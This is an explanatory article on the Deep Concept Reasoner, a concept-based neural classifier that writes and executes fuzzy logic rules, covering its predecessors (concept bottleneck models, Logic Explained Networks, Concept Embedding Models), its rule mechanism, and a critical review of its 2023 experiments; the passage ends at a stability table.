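# The Deep Concept Reasoner: neural networks that write logic rules and execute them

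## Concept-based networks before 2023 and the problem they left

The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) is a neural network for classification. For each input, it writes a short logic rule, such as "yellow and not round", and evaluates that rule to make its prediction. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues presented it in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Neural networks often classify more accurately than models a person can read, such as short decision trees, and DCR is an attempt to get both accuracy and readability from one model.

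DCR is a concept-based model, a type of model that detects concepts in an input before it predicts a class. A concept is a property with a human name, such as "yellow" or "round". Most of DCR's parts come from two earlier models by an overlapping group of researchers: Logic Explained Networks, which produced rules, and Concept Embedding Models, which were accurate. Both build on a simpler design, the concept bottleneck model.

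### Concepts between the input and the answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an idea that researchers had tried on faces and animals around 2009, but that ordinary neural networks soon overtook in accuracy. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept encoder, g, turns raw input x, such as pixels, into one number per concept. The task predictor, f, turns those numbers into a class, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). In the simplest version, each number is a truth degree, the extent from 0 to 1 to which the concept is present according to the model.

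Suppose a shop's till identifies fruit from a photograph. A banana lies end-on to the camera, the encoder outputs "yellow" 0.9 and "round" 0.8, and the task predictor predicts "lemon". The cashier can see that the fruit is not round, so she sets "round" to 0. The task predictor runs again and predicts "banana".

A cashier could have typed "banana" herself, but correcting a concept by hand matters more where people judge concepts better than classes. For example, many people can name the colour of a bird's wing without knowing the species. A radiologist may recognise that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact but still want the model's grade for the whole knee.

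Koh and colleagues tried the design on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 visual attributes. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a root mean square error of 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, slightly lower than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On the birds, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of photographs, and the ordinary network 17.5%. Correcting two concepts per x-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, though the corrections came from the dataset's labels rather than a radiologist. The same test on birds also assumed that experts never misjudge a concept, which makes its gains optimistic.

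A bottleneck shows a user which concepts the model detected, but not necessarily how the model combined them. For example, the task predictor for the x-rays was itself a three-layer neural network.

### Formulas extracted from a network

Logic Explained Networks (LENs) address that second step. A LEN is a task predictor that takes truth degrees as input and is trained to rely on few concepts, so that a short logic formula can describe what it does. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) presents the version closest to DCR.

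For each class, the network sums the absolute values of the weights leaving each concept. A softmax function turns these sums into shares αⱼ that add up to 1. The network divides every share by the largest to give each concept a score, so the most important concept scores 1. It then multiplies each concept's truth degree by that score before processing it further. The training loss includes a penalty proportional to the entropy of the shares, −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ. Entropy is zero when one concept has a share of 1 and greatest when all shares are equal, so training lowers the scores of concepts that are not needed to predict the class.

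After training, the extraction procedure runs data through the network, rounds every truth degree and output to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5, and collects the results in a truth table. Each row with output 1 becomes an "and" of literals (concepts or their negations), and an "or" joins these rows into the formula. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that has learned "exactly one of the two". The inputs (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3) round to (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the network's output rounds to 1 for both, so the formula is "(not c₁ and c₂) or (c₁ and not c₂)", which is correct.

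But the network never uses this formula to predict, and the two can disagree. Rounding removes differences that affect the network's output. In an example from Barbiero and colleagues, (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become (0, 1). If the network's output were 0.4 for one input and 0.6 for the other, every formula over rounded concepts would get one of them wrong. The procedure also omits any concept whose score is below 0.5, although the network still uses that concept at reduced strength. It then ranks the rows by how many examples they cover and adds them only while the formula's accuracy on held-out data improves, so the formula may omit rare cases.

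The usual measure of the disagreement is fidelity, the percentage of unseen examples on which the formula and the network give the same answer. The table shows fidelity for the entropy-based network and three other LENs, which differ in how they reduce the number of concepts. The ψ network limits the connections into every neuron, the μ network discards input concepts once for the whole network, and the ReLU network selects concepts afresh for each example. The entropy-based figures come from Barbiero and colleagues and the rest from Ciravegna and colleagues, so small differences between columns mean little.

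| Task | ψ network | ReLU network | μ network | Entropy-based network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of intensive-care patients (MIMIC-II) | 51.63 | 75.62 | 88.37 | 79.11 | 100 |
| Electoral democracy or not (V-Dem) | 69.67 | 96.36 | 94.73 | 90.90 | 100 |
| Odd or even digit (MNIST) | 65.68 | 99.85 | 99.83 | 99.63 | 100 |
| Bird species (CUB) | 77.34 | 89.28 | 95.21 | 99.86 | 100 |

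On birds and digits, the entropy-based formula almost always agrees with the network. On intensive-care patients it contradicts the network about one time in five, and a doctor reading the formula can't tell which cases those are. Decision trees score 100% because a tree predicts by following the same branches that make up its rule. Their explanations are faithful, in the sense that they state the computation that produced the prediction. The trees were also less accurate. On the birds, Barbiero and colleagues measured 81.6% for trees and 93.0% for the entropy-based network. They had capped the height of the trees to keep the rules comparably short, which accounts for part of the gap.

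### What one number per concept loses, and what it hides

Like the basic bottleneck model, a LEN is also limited by receiving only a single number for each concept. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) built an artificial dataset, Dot, for which one number per concept is not enough. Each example contains two hidden arrows in the plane. The class is whether their dot product is positive, meaning that they point broadly the same way. The two concepts record only which side of a fixed reference direction each arrow falls on.

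Suppose the first arrow is (2, −1). Its dot product with the second arrow is 5 if the second is also (2, −1), and −4 if the second is (−1, 2). Both possible second arrows fall on the same side of the reference direction (1, 1), so the concepts take the same values in both cases even though the class changes. A concept set like this is incomplete, meaning that its truth values do not determine the class. Incomplete sets are common in practice because people have to label concepts by hand, which is expensive.

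Some bottleneck models nevertheless do better than their concepts should allow. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the class is positive if at least two of them hold. They gave models only two of the concepts and measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5). A network that received the true 0-or-1 values of the two concepts reached 0.875. The bottleneck model, whose encoder and predictor trained together, reached 0.999. Its two truth degrees also encoded information about the third concept, and each alone predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75.

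This is called leakage, and it can occur without joint training. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained an encoder to detect "is a 4" and "is a 5" in handwritten digits, froze it, and then trained a predictor to tell odd digits from even ones. The predictor's data contained no 4s or 5s, and odd and even digits were equally common. Since both concepts were always false, they should have been useless and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A truth degree depends on how far an input lies from the encoder's boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance varies with the general shape of the digit. One image may get 0.02 for "is a 4" and another 0.001. Both values amount to "no", but the difference helps a predictor tell the images apart.

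This undermines explanations, since a predictor that appears to rely on "is a 4" is in fact relying on something that has no name. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raised similar doubts by using tools to trace learned concepts back to the input, where they corresponded to nothing meaningful.

An obvious remedy for leakage is to use hard concepts, whose truth degrees are rounded to 0 or 1 before they reach the task predictor. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data designed so that the concepts carry no information about the class. Unrounded degrees gave high accuracy, all of it from leakage, and rounding lowered accuracy to about 0.5, as expected for uninformative concepts.

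Whether rounding stops leakage altogether depends on the definition. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c), the amount by which the unrounded degrees ĉ reduce uncertainty H about the class y when the hard values c are already known. A model that uses only c has no leakage by this measure, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) also defines hard models as free of leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues had a broader notion of leakage, and found that even a modest number of random, meaningless hard concepts captured more about the digit images than one would expect. Rounding removes the main channel for leakage, but it also removes any accuracy gained through that channel, and this loss can be large when the concept set is incomplete.

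In LENs, leakage can also change a prediction in ways the formula cannot explain, because the network can exploit information that leaks through the unrounded degrees, while the formula contains only rounded ones.

### Two vectors per concept

Concept Embedding Models (CEMs) give each concept more room. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced the single number with a concept embedding, a vector of learned numbers that represents one concept for one input. For concept i the network produces two vectors, **c**ᵢ⁺ for the case that the concept is present and **c**ᵢ⁻ for the case that it is absent. A small scoring function reads both and outputs the probability pᵢ that the concept is present. The embedding is the mixture

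**c**ᵢ = pᵢ **c**ᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) **c**ᵢ⁻

For example, if pᵢ = 0.75, **c**ᵢ⁺ = (2, 0) and **c**ᵢ⁻ = (0, 4), the embedding is (1.5, 1). The task predictor receives the concatenated embeddings of all concepts.

An expert can still easily correct a concept by hand. If the model gives a concept a probability pᵢ of 0.1 and the expert knows that it is present, she sets pᵢ to 1 and the embedding becomes **c**ᵢ⁺. To make the predictor respond to such corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues inserted the true value of each concept with probability 0.25 during training.

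CEMs improved accuracy most where concept sets were incomplete. On Dot, they improved it by up to 45% over models that pass on only truth degrees. In a task built from CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the 256 classes depended on eight attributes, but the model received only six as concepts. CEMs still beat an ordinary network without concepts by 5%. All the concept-based models detected the concepts about equally well, so the advantage came from the other information in the vectors. Adding unlabelled neurons to a bottleneck also raised accuracy, but correcting concepts by hand then had little effect on the predictions. Corrections kept working in CEMs, where everything passes through vectors tied to concepts.

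In the bird experiment, the extra room in a concept's vector held a good deal of information about the final answer, the bird's species. The embeddings for "has white wings" fell into two clear groups, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without, and within each group birds of the same species lay close together.

The task predictor is hard to read for the same reason. In the bird model, each of 112 concepts has an embedding of 16 numbers, so the predictor takes 1,792 numbers as input. It is a linear layer, which people usually consider transparent, but its weights apply to entries that have no assigned meaning. In the DCR paper, Barbiero and colleagues give [2.3, 0.3, −3.5, …] as an embedding of "yellow". A decision tree trained on such vectors might branch on whether the third entry exceeds −1, which nobody can translate into a statement about bananas. Espinosa Zarlenga and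 colleagues had presented the list of probabilities pᵢ as the model's explanation. A user can see from that list which concepts the model detected, but not how they led to the class.

### Logic on degrees

LEN formulas needed rounding because ordinary logic accepts only true and false. Fuzzy logic accepts any degree from 0 to 1. Negation is 1 − x. For "and" and "or" there are several conventions, which *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) sets out side by side, and two of them matter for DCR:

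| | x and y | x or y |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(x, y) | max(x, y) |
| Product | x · y | x + y − x · y |

If "yellow" has a truth value of 0.9 and "round" has 0.2, then "not round" has 0.8. "Yellow and not round" is then 0.8 under Gödel logic and 0.72 under product logic, while "yellow or not round" is 0.9 under Gödel and 0.98 under product. When every input is exactly 0 or 1, both give the same results as ordinary logic.

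Gödel and product operators can give very different values for long rules. Ten literals at 0.9 each, joined by "and", give 0.9 under Gödel but only about 0.35 under product. With Gödel operators, rounding the inputs before evaluating a rule gives the same answer as rounding the result afterwards, except for ties at exactly 0.5. Under product the two can differ, since 0.6 and 0.6 both round to true while their product, 0.36, rounds to false. Gradients can pass through both kinds of operator, so a rule built from either can be part of a neural network during training.

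### The position in early 2023

By then Barbiero's group had models with complementary defects. A LEN produced a rule, but it read only truth degrees, and the rule was a description written after training. A CEM had the capacity of embeddings but could not give a logic explanation of its predictions, as Barbiero's doctoral thesis, *Deep concept reasoning*, points out. Stacking a LEN on a CEM does not help, because the LEN's rules would refer to individual embedding entries, which have no meaning. The group proposed using embeddings only to write the rule and truth degrees to evaluate it.

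## How the Deep Concept Reasoner builds and executes a rule

DCR keeps the concept encoder of a CEM, which produces an embedding and a truth degree for every concept, but replaces the linear layer that follows. Small neural networks use the embeddings to build a rule. Fuzzy-logic operators then evaluate the rule using only the truth degrees, and the resulting number is the model's output for a class. Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) call these two stages "neural generation" and "interpretable execution" in their conference tutorial, *Foundations of Interpretable Deep Learning*.

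Turning a CEM into a Deep Concept Reasoner takes a small code change. The *Deep Concept Reasoning tutorial* for the group's own software library (PyTorch, Explain!) starts with a CEM whose last layer receives only embeddings. It then replaces that layer with one that receives both embeddings and truth degrees.

### The form of a rule

For one input and one class j, the rule has the form

ŷⱼ ⇔ ⋀ lⱼᵢ  (over all concepts i with rⱼᵢ = 1)

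Here ŷⱼ is the prediction for the class and ⋀ means "and". The literal lⱼᵢ is either concept i or its negation, and rⱼᵢ is 1 if the concept is relevant to the class and 0 otherwise. Barbiero and colleagues use the example of a banana, with the concepts "soft", "round" and "yellow". A simple rule defines it as "not round and yellow", where "yellow" has a positive role and "round" a negative one. "Soft" is irrelevant because bananas can be soft or hard.

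The rules contain no "or", so a single rule cannot express a class such as "exactly one of the two concepts is present". DCR can still learn that class because it writes a new rule for every input. The rule can be "not c₁ and c₂" when only the second concept is present, and "c₁ and not c₂" when only the first is.

DCR also writes a separate rule for every class. For a photograph of a banana, it writes a rule for "banana", which should evaluate to true, and another for "lemon", which should evaluate to false.

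### Role, relevance and conjunction

Each class has two small networks, φ for role and ψ for relevance. Both take the embedding of one concept at a time and output a number from 0 to 1. The same φ processes "soft", "round" and "yellow" in turn, so the embedding is its only information about which concept it has been given. This design also makes the networks independent of the number of concepts, and a trained DCR can run on a different set of concepts without retraining.

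For a given class, let φᵢ and ψᵢ be the outputs of the two networks for concept i, and let cᵢ be the concept's truth degree. If φᵢ is 1, the literal is the concept itself and its truth degree should be cᵢ. If φᵢ is 0, the literal is the negation and its truth degree should be 1 − cᵢ. The logical operator "if and only if" behaves in just this way, so the truth degree of the literal is

ℓᵢ = (φᵢ ⇔ cᵢ) = min{ max(1 − φᵢ, cᵢ), max(1 − cᵢ, φᵢ) }

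The two maxima stand for "φᵢ implies cᵢ" and "cᵢ implies φᵢ", since "a implies b" means "not a, or b". The literal is true to the extent that the role and the concept agree.

The next step removes irrelevant concepts. In a chain of "and"s, a term that is always true makes no difference, so DCR replaces an irrelevant literal with 1:

ℓᵢʳ = (not ψᵢ, or ℓᵢ) = max(1 − ψᵢ, ℓᵢ)

With ψᵢ = 0 the result is 1 whatever the literal says, and with ψᵢ = 1 the literal passes through unchanged. Finally, DCR joins the filtered literals of all k concepts with "and", which gives the output

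ŷ = min(ℓ₁ʳ, …, ℓₖʳ)

The minima and maxima come from Gödel logic, which Barbiero and colleagues used in their experiments, though the design also permits other fuzzy logics.

Training doesn't require labelled rules. In the library's tutorial, the training loss is the concept error plus half the class error. Every step is differentiable, so gradients from the class error reach φ and ψ, which gradually learn to produce rules that are true for the correct class and false for the others. Because each class's output is the minimum of its literals' values, its gradient passes back only through the literal with the lowest value.

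### The banana in numbers

Barbiero and colleagues work through the banana example with values of exactly 0 and 1. Intermediate values, invented here for illustration, show more of how the formulas behave:

| | Soft | Round | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth degree c | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Role φ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Relevance ψ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Literal ℓ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Filtered literal ℓʳ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

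For "round", the two maxima are max(0.9, 0.2) = 0.9 and max(0.8, 0.1) = 0.8. The smaller, 0.8, is the truth degree of "not round". The role of "soft" is undecided at 0.5, which fixes its literal at 0.5 however soft the fruit is. Without the relevance step, this literal would reduce the output to 0.5. Because "soft" has low relevance, the step raises its literal to 0.9, and the output for "banana" is min(0.9, 0.8, 0.8) = 0.8.

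Only the weakest literal determines the output, so if the fruit were a clearer yellow, at 0.95, the output would still be 0.8 because of "round". Even a perfect banana could not score above 0.9 under these relevances, because "soft" has a relevance of 0.1 rather than 0.

Now suppose the truth degree of "round" is 0.9 and the rule stays the same. The literal for "round" falls to 0.1, and so does the output. The model no longer classifies the fruit as a banana, which is consistent with the rule "not round and yellow".

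But the rule may also change. A CEM uses the truth degree to mix the two vectors behind each embedding, so correcting "round" changes its embedding, and φ and ψ receive a different vector. If φ now gave "round" a role of 0.9, its literal would be 0.9 and the output would again be 0.8, but under the rule "round and yellow".

A reader could not have predicted this from the first rule, which only shows how the output changes when the truth degrees change and the embeddings stay fixed. To see how a correction affects the whole model, a user has to run the rule generator again.

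### How concepts compete for a place in the rule

A rule with 112 literals would be of little use to anyone, so Barbiero and colleagues designed ψ to make concepts compete. Inside ψ, a network first gives each concept a score sᵢ. A log-softmax function then compares the scores:

γᵢ = sᵢ − log Σ exp(sₘ)  (summing over all concepts m)

The value of γᵢ is never above zero, and it is further below zero for concepts with relatively low scores. The relevance is

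ψᵢ = σ(γᵢ − τ · γ̄)

where γ̄ is the average of all the γ values and τ is a parameter that the user sets. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The same formula appears in PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.nn.functional*, part of a newer library, under the name soft_select.

At τ = 1, the logarithm cancels out and the relevance is σ(sᵢ − s̄), where s̄ is the average score. Concepts that score above the average get a relevance above 0.5. If one concept's score rises, the average rises too, and the relevance of the other concepts falls. A correction to "round" can therefore also change the relevance of "soft" and "yellow".

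If all scores are equal, every concept has a relevance of 0.5. Each concept is therefore half selected, although Barbiero and colleagues describe this as selecting half of the concepts. A concept's filtered literal then cannot fall below 0.5, so a false literal can lower the output to 0.5 but no further.

Since γ̄ is negative, a higher τ increases every relevance and lets more concepts into the rule. Suppose "soft" has a score of 0 and the other two concepts have scores of 3:

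| τ | Relevance of "soft" | Relevance of "round" and "yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the rule is empty at τ = 0, has two literals at τ = 1 and τ = 2, and has all three at τ = 3.

In most of their experiments, Barbiero and colleagues set τ to 100, which effectively switches off the competition when there are few concepts. Under the formula, no relevance can fall below 0.5 if τ is at least as large as the number of concepts, and with two or three concepts and τ = 100, every relevance is practically 1. The rules on their artificial datasets do contain all two or three concepts. But two other figures they report at τ = 100 do not fit the formula. The rules average about 14 literals on a task with 30 molecular concepts and have a single literal on face photographs with three concepts. Either the code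 behind those figures differed from the published formula, or they counted literals in some other way.

### From local rules to a global rule

The rule that DCR executes contains decimal roles and relevances, which are awkward to read. To make it readable, Barbiero and colleagues Booleanise the rule by rounding these decimals to true or false. In the banana example, "soft" drops out, "round" is negated and "yellow" stays as it is, leaving "not round and yellow".

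Rounding causes fewer problems here than in a LEN, because the Gödel operators ensure that the Booleanised rule is true whenever the fuzzy output is above 0.5. But rounding does remove the ranking of classes. If "banana" scores 0.8 and "lemon" scores 0.6, both Booleanised rules are true, and they don't show the reader which class scored higher.

A local rule covers only one input. To summarise a class, Barbiero and colleagues collect the rules that DCR writes for the training examples, convert them to Boolean form and join them with "or". For the class "exactly one of the two", this gives "(not c₁ and c₂) or (c₁ and not c₂)". The software also reports how many examples produced each part. In the tutorial's sample output, 94 examples produced "not c₀ and not c₁".

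The counts help identify flukes. In a task where DCR had to add two handwritten digits, one part of the global rule made 3 and 6 add up to 8. It had a count of 1, while every correct part had a count of at least 72.

Barbiero and colleagues concede that the global rule only approximates the model. In the fruit example, suppose DCR writes "not round and yellow" for ripe bananas and "not soft and not round and not yellow" for unripe ones. The global rule for "banana" joins the two with "or". A cucumber is also not soft, not round and not yellow, so the global rule classifies it as a banana. The model itself may classify it correctly, since it writes a new rule from the cucumber's own embeddings. If that rule is "not round and yellow", the output for "banana" is false because the cucumber is not yellow.

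The cucumber and the unripe banana have the same truth values, so no fixed formula over these three concepts can separate them. DCR can separate them if their embeddings differ enough to produce different rules. It can therefore benefit from embeddings when the concept set is incomplete, but its global rule can fail in that situation for the same reason.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the prediction, such as a higher income on a rejected loan application. Barbiero and colleagues use the rule to search for such changes. They rank the rule's concepts by relevance and invert the truth degree of the most relevant one. If the prediction stays the same, they also invert the next, and so on until the prediction changes.

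In the banana example, "yellow" comes first, with a relevance of 0.95. Inverting its truth degree from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the output to 0.2 if the rule stays fixed. The explanation is that if the fruit had not been yellow, the model would not have classified it as a banana.

Since a rule is a chain of "and"s, inverting one clearly relevant literal is enough to make it false. This may not make another class's rule true, so the search may have to continue. In Barbiero and colleagues' examples, one inversion was enough for "exactly one of the two", while an example with face photographs took all three. The procedure is quick but does not guarantee the smallest change, because it inverts concepts in order of relevance and never restores one.

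### The case for faithfulness

Barbiero and colleagues argue that DCR explains its predictions better than earlier models because evaluating the rule is the last step of the computation. Anyone who evaluates the fuzzy rule by hand, with its roles and relevances, gets exactly the model's output. A LEN's formula comes from a separate procedure after training, and a CEM has no formula.

An exact rule also helps users locate errors. If DCR fails to recognise a banana, the user can check whether a truth degree is wrong, such as 0.9 for "round", or whether the rule contains the wrong literals. With a LEN, the formula may also not match what the network did.

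According to Barbiero and colleagues, explicitly executing the rule gives the user "full knowledge and control over the concept-to-task decision-making process". The user does have full knowledge of how a local rule is evaluated, as long as they look at its fuzzy version. The claim of full control is weaker, because correcting a concept can also change the rule.

The paper also lists two practical limits. Rules can become long when it takes many concepts to tell two classes apart, and DCR needs concept embeddings, which require either labelled concepts or a good method for discovering them.

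The argument for faithfulness also applies only after the rule has been built. A user can see that the rule includes "round" in negated form, but not why, because two neural networks determine this from vectors without assigned meanings. Later critics objected that these networks make the real decision.

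## What the 2023 experiments tested and found

Barbiero and colleagues tested DCR on six datasets to see whether it classifies more accurately than other readable models, and whether its rules are correct, stable and useful for finding counterfactuals. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and averaged the results. No human users took part, so the experiments cannot show whether people understand or trust DCR's rules.

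### The six datasets

| Dataset | Input | Concepts | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | Two numbers between 0 and 1 | Whether each number exceeds 0.5 | Whether exactly one concept is true |
| Trigonometry | Seven numbers computed from three hidden numbers | Whether each hidden number is positive | Whether the first two hidden numbers have a positive sum |
| Dot | The sum and difference of two hidden arrows | Which side of a reference direction each arrow falls on | Whether the arrows' dot product is positive |
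| MNIST-Addition | Two images of handwritten digits | The digit in each image, without labels | The sum of the digits |
| CelebA | Face photographs | Three facial attributes, partly different at training and test | A class built from facial attributes |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 molecules | 30 structures found by clustering | Whether the molecule causes mutations |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had designed the first three datasets, each with 3,000 artificial examples, for their work on CEMs. The concepts determine the class in XOR but not in Trigonometry or Dot.

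In Trigonometry, the signs of the first two hidden numbers determine the class only when they match, which happens half of the time. When the signs differ, the sum can be positive, as with −1 and 3, or negative, as with −3 and 1. A predictor that knows only the true signs can therefore reach an AUC of at most 87.5%.

The limit is lower for Dot, where a predictor that knows only which side of the reference direction each arrow falls on can reach an AUC of at most 75%. This is because the arrows' dot product is positive three times out of four when they fall on the same side and one time in four when they fall on opposite sides.

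A predictor given unrounded truth degrees can exceed these limits. For example, an encoder might output 0.6 for a hidden number just above zero and 0.99 for a large one, which helps the predictor guess the sign of the sum. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built Trigonometry to show this advantage of degrees over yes-or-no values, and Dot to show the advantage of embeddings over degrees.

For these three datasets and CelebA, a CEM trained on concept labels supplied the embeddings and truth degrees. Mutagenicity has no concept labels, so Barbiero and colleagues first trained a graph neural network, which processes a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to predict the class. A tool called GCExplainer then grouped the network's vectors for individual atoms into 30 clusters, and each cluster became a concept. To interpret a cluster, a person has to look at sample molecules and find what they have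 in common.

### Accuracy

On every dataset except MNIST-Addition, Barbiero and colleagues compared DCR with four other task predictors: decision trees, logistic regression, XGBoost and the ReLU network, which is one of the LENs. Decision trees and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, are easy to read. XGBoost combines many decision trees and is usually too large to read. Barbiero and colleagues trained each of the four predictors once on truth degrees and once on embeddings. They counted a model as interpretable only if it used truth degrees, since the entries of an embedding have no assigned meaning.

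The paper's main accuracy claim is that DCR improves on interpretable concept-based models by up to about 25% in AUC. Those models received only truth degrees, while DCR also received embeddings. The gain was largest on Dot and CelebA, where the embeddings contain more information than the truth degrees by design. If the figure is in percentage points, a gain of 25 on Dot would equal the full gap between the 75% limit for yes-or-no concepts and a perfect score.

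CEMs had already shown that embeddings help on Dot. The new finding is that a model can benefit from embeddings and still make its prediction by evaluating a rule over named concepts.

Barbiero and colleagues use black-box models with access to the same embeddings as a reference for the accuracy possible without readable rules, and do not claim that DCR is more accurate than these models. They also note that embeddings improved decision trees and logistic regression in most cases. They published the scores only as a bar chart, so small differences between DCR and the black boxes are hard to judge.

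Barbiero and colleagues used CelebA to test whether a model still works when the concepts change between training and testing. They trained every model on the three most frequent facial attributes and tested it on the third, fourth and fifth most frequent, so only one attribute appeared in both sets. DCR needs no modification for this, because its rule generator processes one embedding at a time. If "beard" and "moustache" have similar embeddings, a rule generator trained on one may also work for the other.

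The other models need a fixed list of inputs, so Barbiero and colleagues filled the missing places with zeros. The interpretable ones then performed almost at random. This is unsurprising, because a decision tree cannot learn what "moustache" implies if it has only ever received zeros for it. DCR has a real advantage in this experiment when the available concepts change, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the zero-padding. The experiment does not show how much accuracy DCR would add if every model could train on the test concepts.

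The accuracy comparison was also small in scale. The models received two or three concepts at a time on every dataset except Mutagenicity. Barbiero and colleagues left the bird photographs, which have many more concepts, out of this comparison. They used the photographs to train DCR and study the effect of τ on rule length and the time DCR takes to run.

### Learning to add without digit labels

In MNIST-Addition, a model receives two images of digits and is trained only on their sum. A pair might be labeled 9, for example, without any label for the 3 in the first image. The task has 20 concepts (ten possible digits for each image) and 19 classes (the sums from 0 to 18).

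Barbiero and colleagues compared DCR with four neural-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logic. These systems received the rules of addition and had to learn only to recognise the digits, whereas DCR had to learn the rules as well.

| System | Received the rules of addition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Yes | 97.2 |
| DCR | No | 97.4 |
| Embed2Sym | Yes | 97.7 |
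| DeepStochLog | Yes | 97.9 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Yes | 98.0 |

DCR needed two additions for this task. Without concept labels, nothing forces the network to assign a single digit to each image. It might give the first three concepts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for every 7, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for every 4. The first concept would then be the most probable for both digits, so the concepts would not correspond to digits. The rest of the model could still distinguish 7s from 4s by the other two probabilities.

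The first addition, Gumbel-softmax sampling, prevents this by drawing one digit at random according to the probabilities, while still letting gradients pass through during training. The second addition is a separate, ordinary neural network that must predict the sum from the concept values alone, without embeddings. Its training loss helps DCR learn the concepts by pushing the information about each digit into the concept values, so that the model cannot rely only on the embeddings.

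Training also leaves the concepts without names. The fourth concept might stand for the digit 7, for example, so Barbiero and colleagues had to match concepts to digits afterwards. With the concepts matched, the global rules contained the correct sum for all 100 pairs of digits, and their only error was the fluke that made 3 and 6 add up to 8. Because the rules are almost entirely correct, most remaining errors probably come from misread digits. A model that recognises each digit 98.7% of the time would get about 97.4% of pairs right.

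DCR was the only system in this comparison that learned the rules from data, but Barbiero and colleagues did not include an earlier system that had also done so. *Deep Symbolic Learning* (2022) presents that system, which learned to recognise the digits and to add them at the same time. Its developers also matched the learned symbols to digits afterwards.

### Whether the rules are correct

For XOR, Trigonometry and MNIST-Addition, Barbiero and colleagues list nine of DCR's Booleanised rules next to the ground-truth rules, and all nine match. The four XOR rules cover every combination of the two concepts. The MNIST-Addition rules cover sums of 17 and 18, and one rule for 17 is "the first digit is 9 and the second is 8".

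The rules have error rates between 0.00% and 0.02%. The table's caption first describes this as error with respect to the ground truth, but then defines it as how often the Booleanised rule and the fuzzy rule predict different labels. Both versions come from DCR, so the error rate measures only the effect of rounding, which Gödel operators keep close to zero whether or not a rule is correct. The match between the rules and the ground truth is better evidence that the rules are correct.

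The evidence from Trigonometry is limited because the listed rules cover only two of the eight combinations of concepts. One rule assigns class 0 when all three hidden numbers are negative, and the other assigns class 1 when all three are positive. These two cases make up a quarter of the examples. In another half of the examples, the first two numbers have opposite signs, and no rule over the concepts can be reliably correct.

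The paper's appendix states that only the first two hidden numbers affect the class. If so, the third concept should not be in these rules. The group's later library, PyTorch Concepts, defines the class differently in *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.toy*, where the class is positive if the three hidden numbers add up to more than 1. Under that definition the third concept matters, but the rule for class 1 can fail. For example, three hidden numbers of 0.2 are all positive but add up to only 0.6.

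Barbiero and colleagues also compared the average number of literals in DCR's rules with that of decision trees trained on truth degrees:

| Dataset | DCR | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Trigonometry | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Dot | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Mutagenicity | 13.57 | 4.84 |
| CelebA | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With τ at 100, every rule on the three artificial datasets contains every concept and is therefore true for only one combination of concept values. If DCR predicts class 1 with the rule "not c₀ and c₁", for example, the rule gives a reader no more information than a list of the two concept values and the predicted class. These datasets therefore do not test whether DCR can pick out the few concepts that matter.

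The Mutagenicity dataset offers more room for selection but has no ground-truth rules, so Barbiero and colleagues checked whether DCR's rules mention chemical groups with known harmful effects. Many of the rules that predict mutations include phenols or dimethylamines, which can be highly toxic in combination.

This is weak support for the rules. An average rule contains almost half of the 30 concepts, so a given harmful group could easily appear in it by chance, and toxicity is not the same as causing mutations. Some concepts are also hard to interpret. One is little more than a carbon atom, which nearly every organic molecule contains, and two star-shaped structures matter for predictions of both classes.

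### Stability and counterfactuals

An explanation is hard to trust if it changes when the input barely changes. To measure stability, Barbiero and colleagues added small random changes to the inputs, kept only the cases where the prediction stayed the same, and measured how much the explanation changed. They also tested LIME, which explains one prediction of a black box by fitting a simple model to its behaviour on similar inputs, and used it to explain XGBoost's predictions. The table gives the area under the curve of explanation change against the size of the input change, and lower values mean more stable explanations.

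| Model | XOR | Trigonometry | Dot | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logistic regression | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ReLU network | 0.939 | 0.110 | 0.148 | 0.995 |
| LIME on XGBoost | 0.984 | 0.013 | 0.592 | 1.900 |
| DCR | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.165 | 0.000 |

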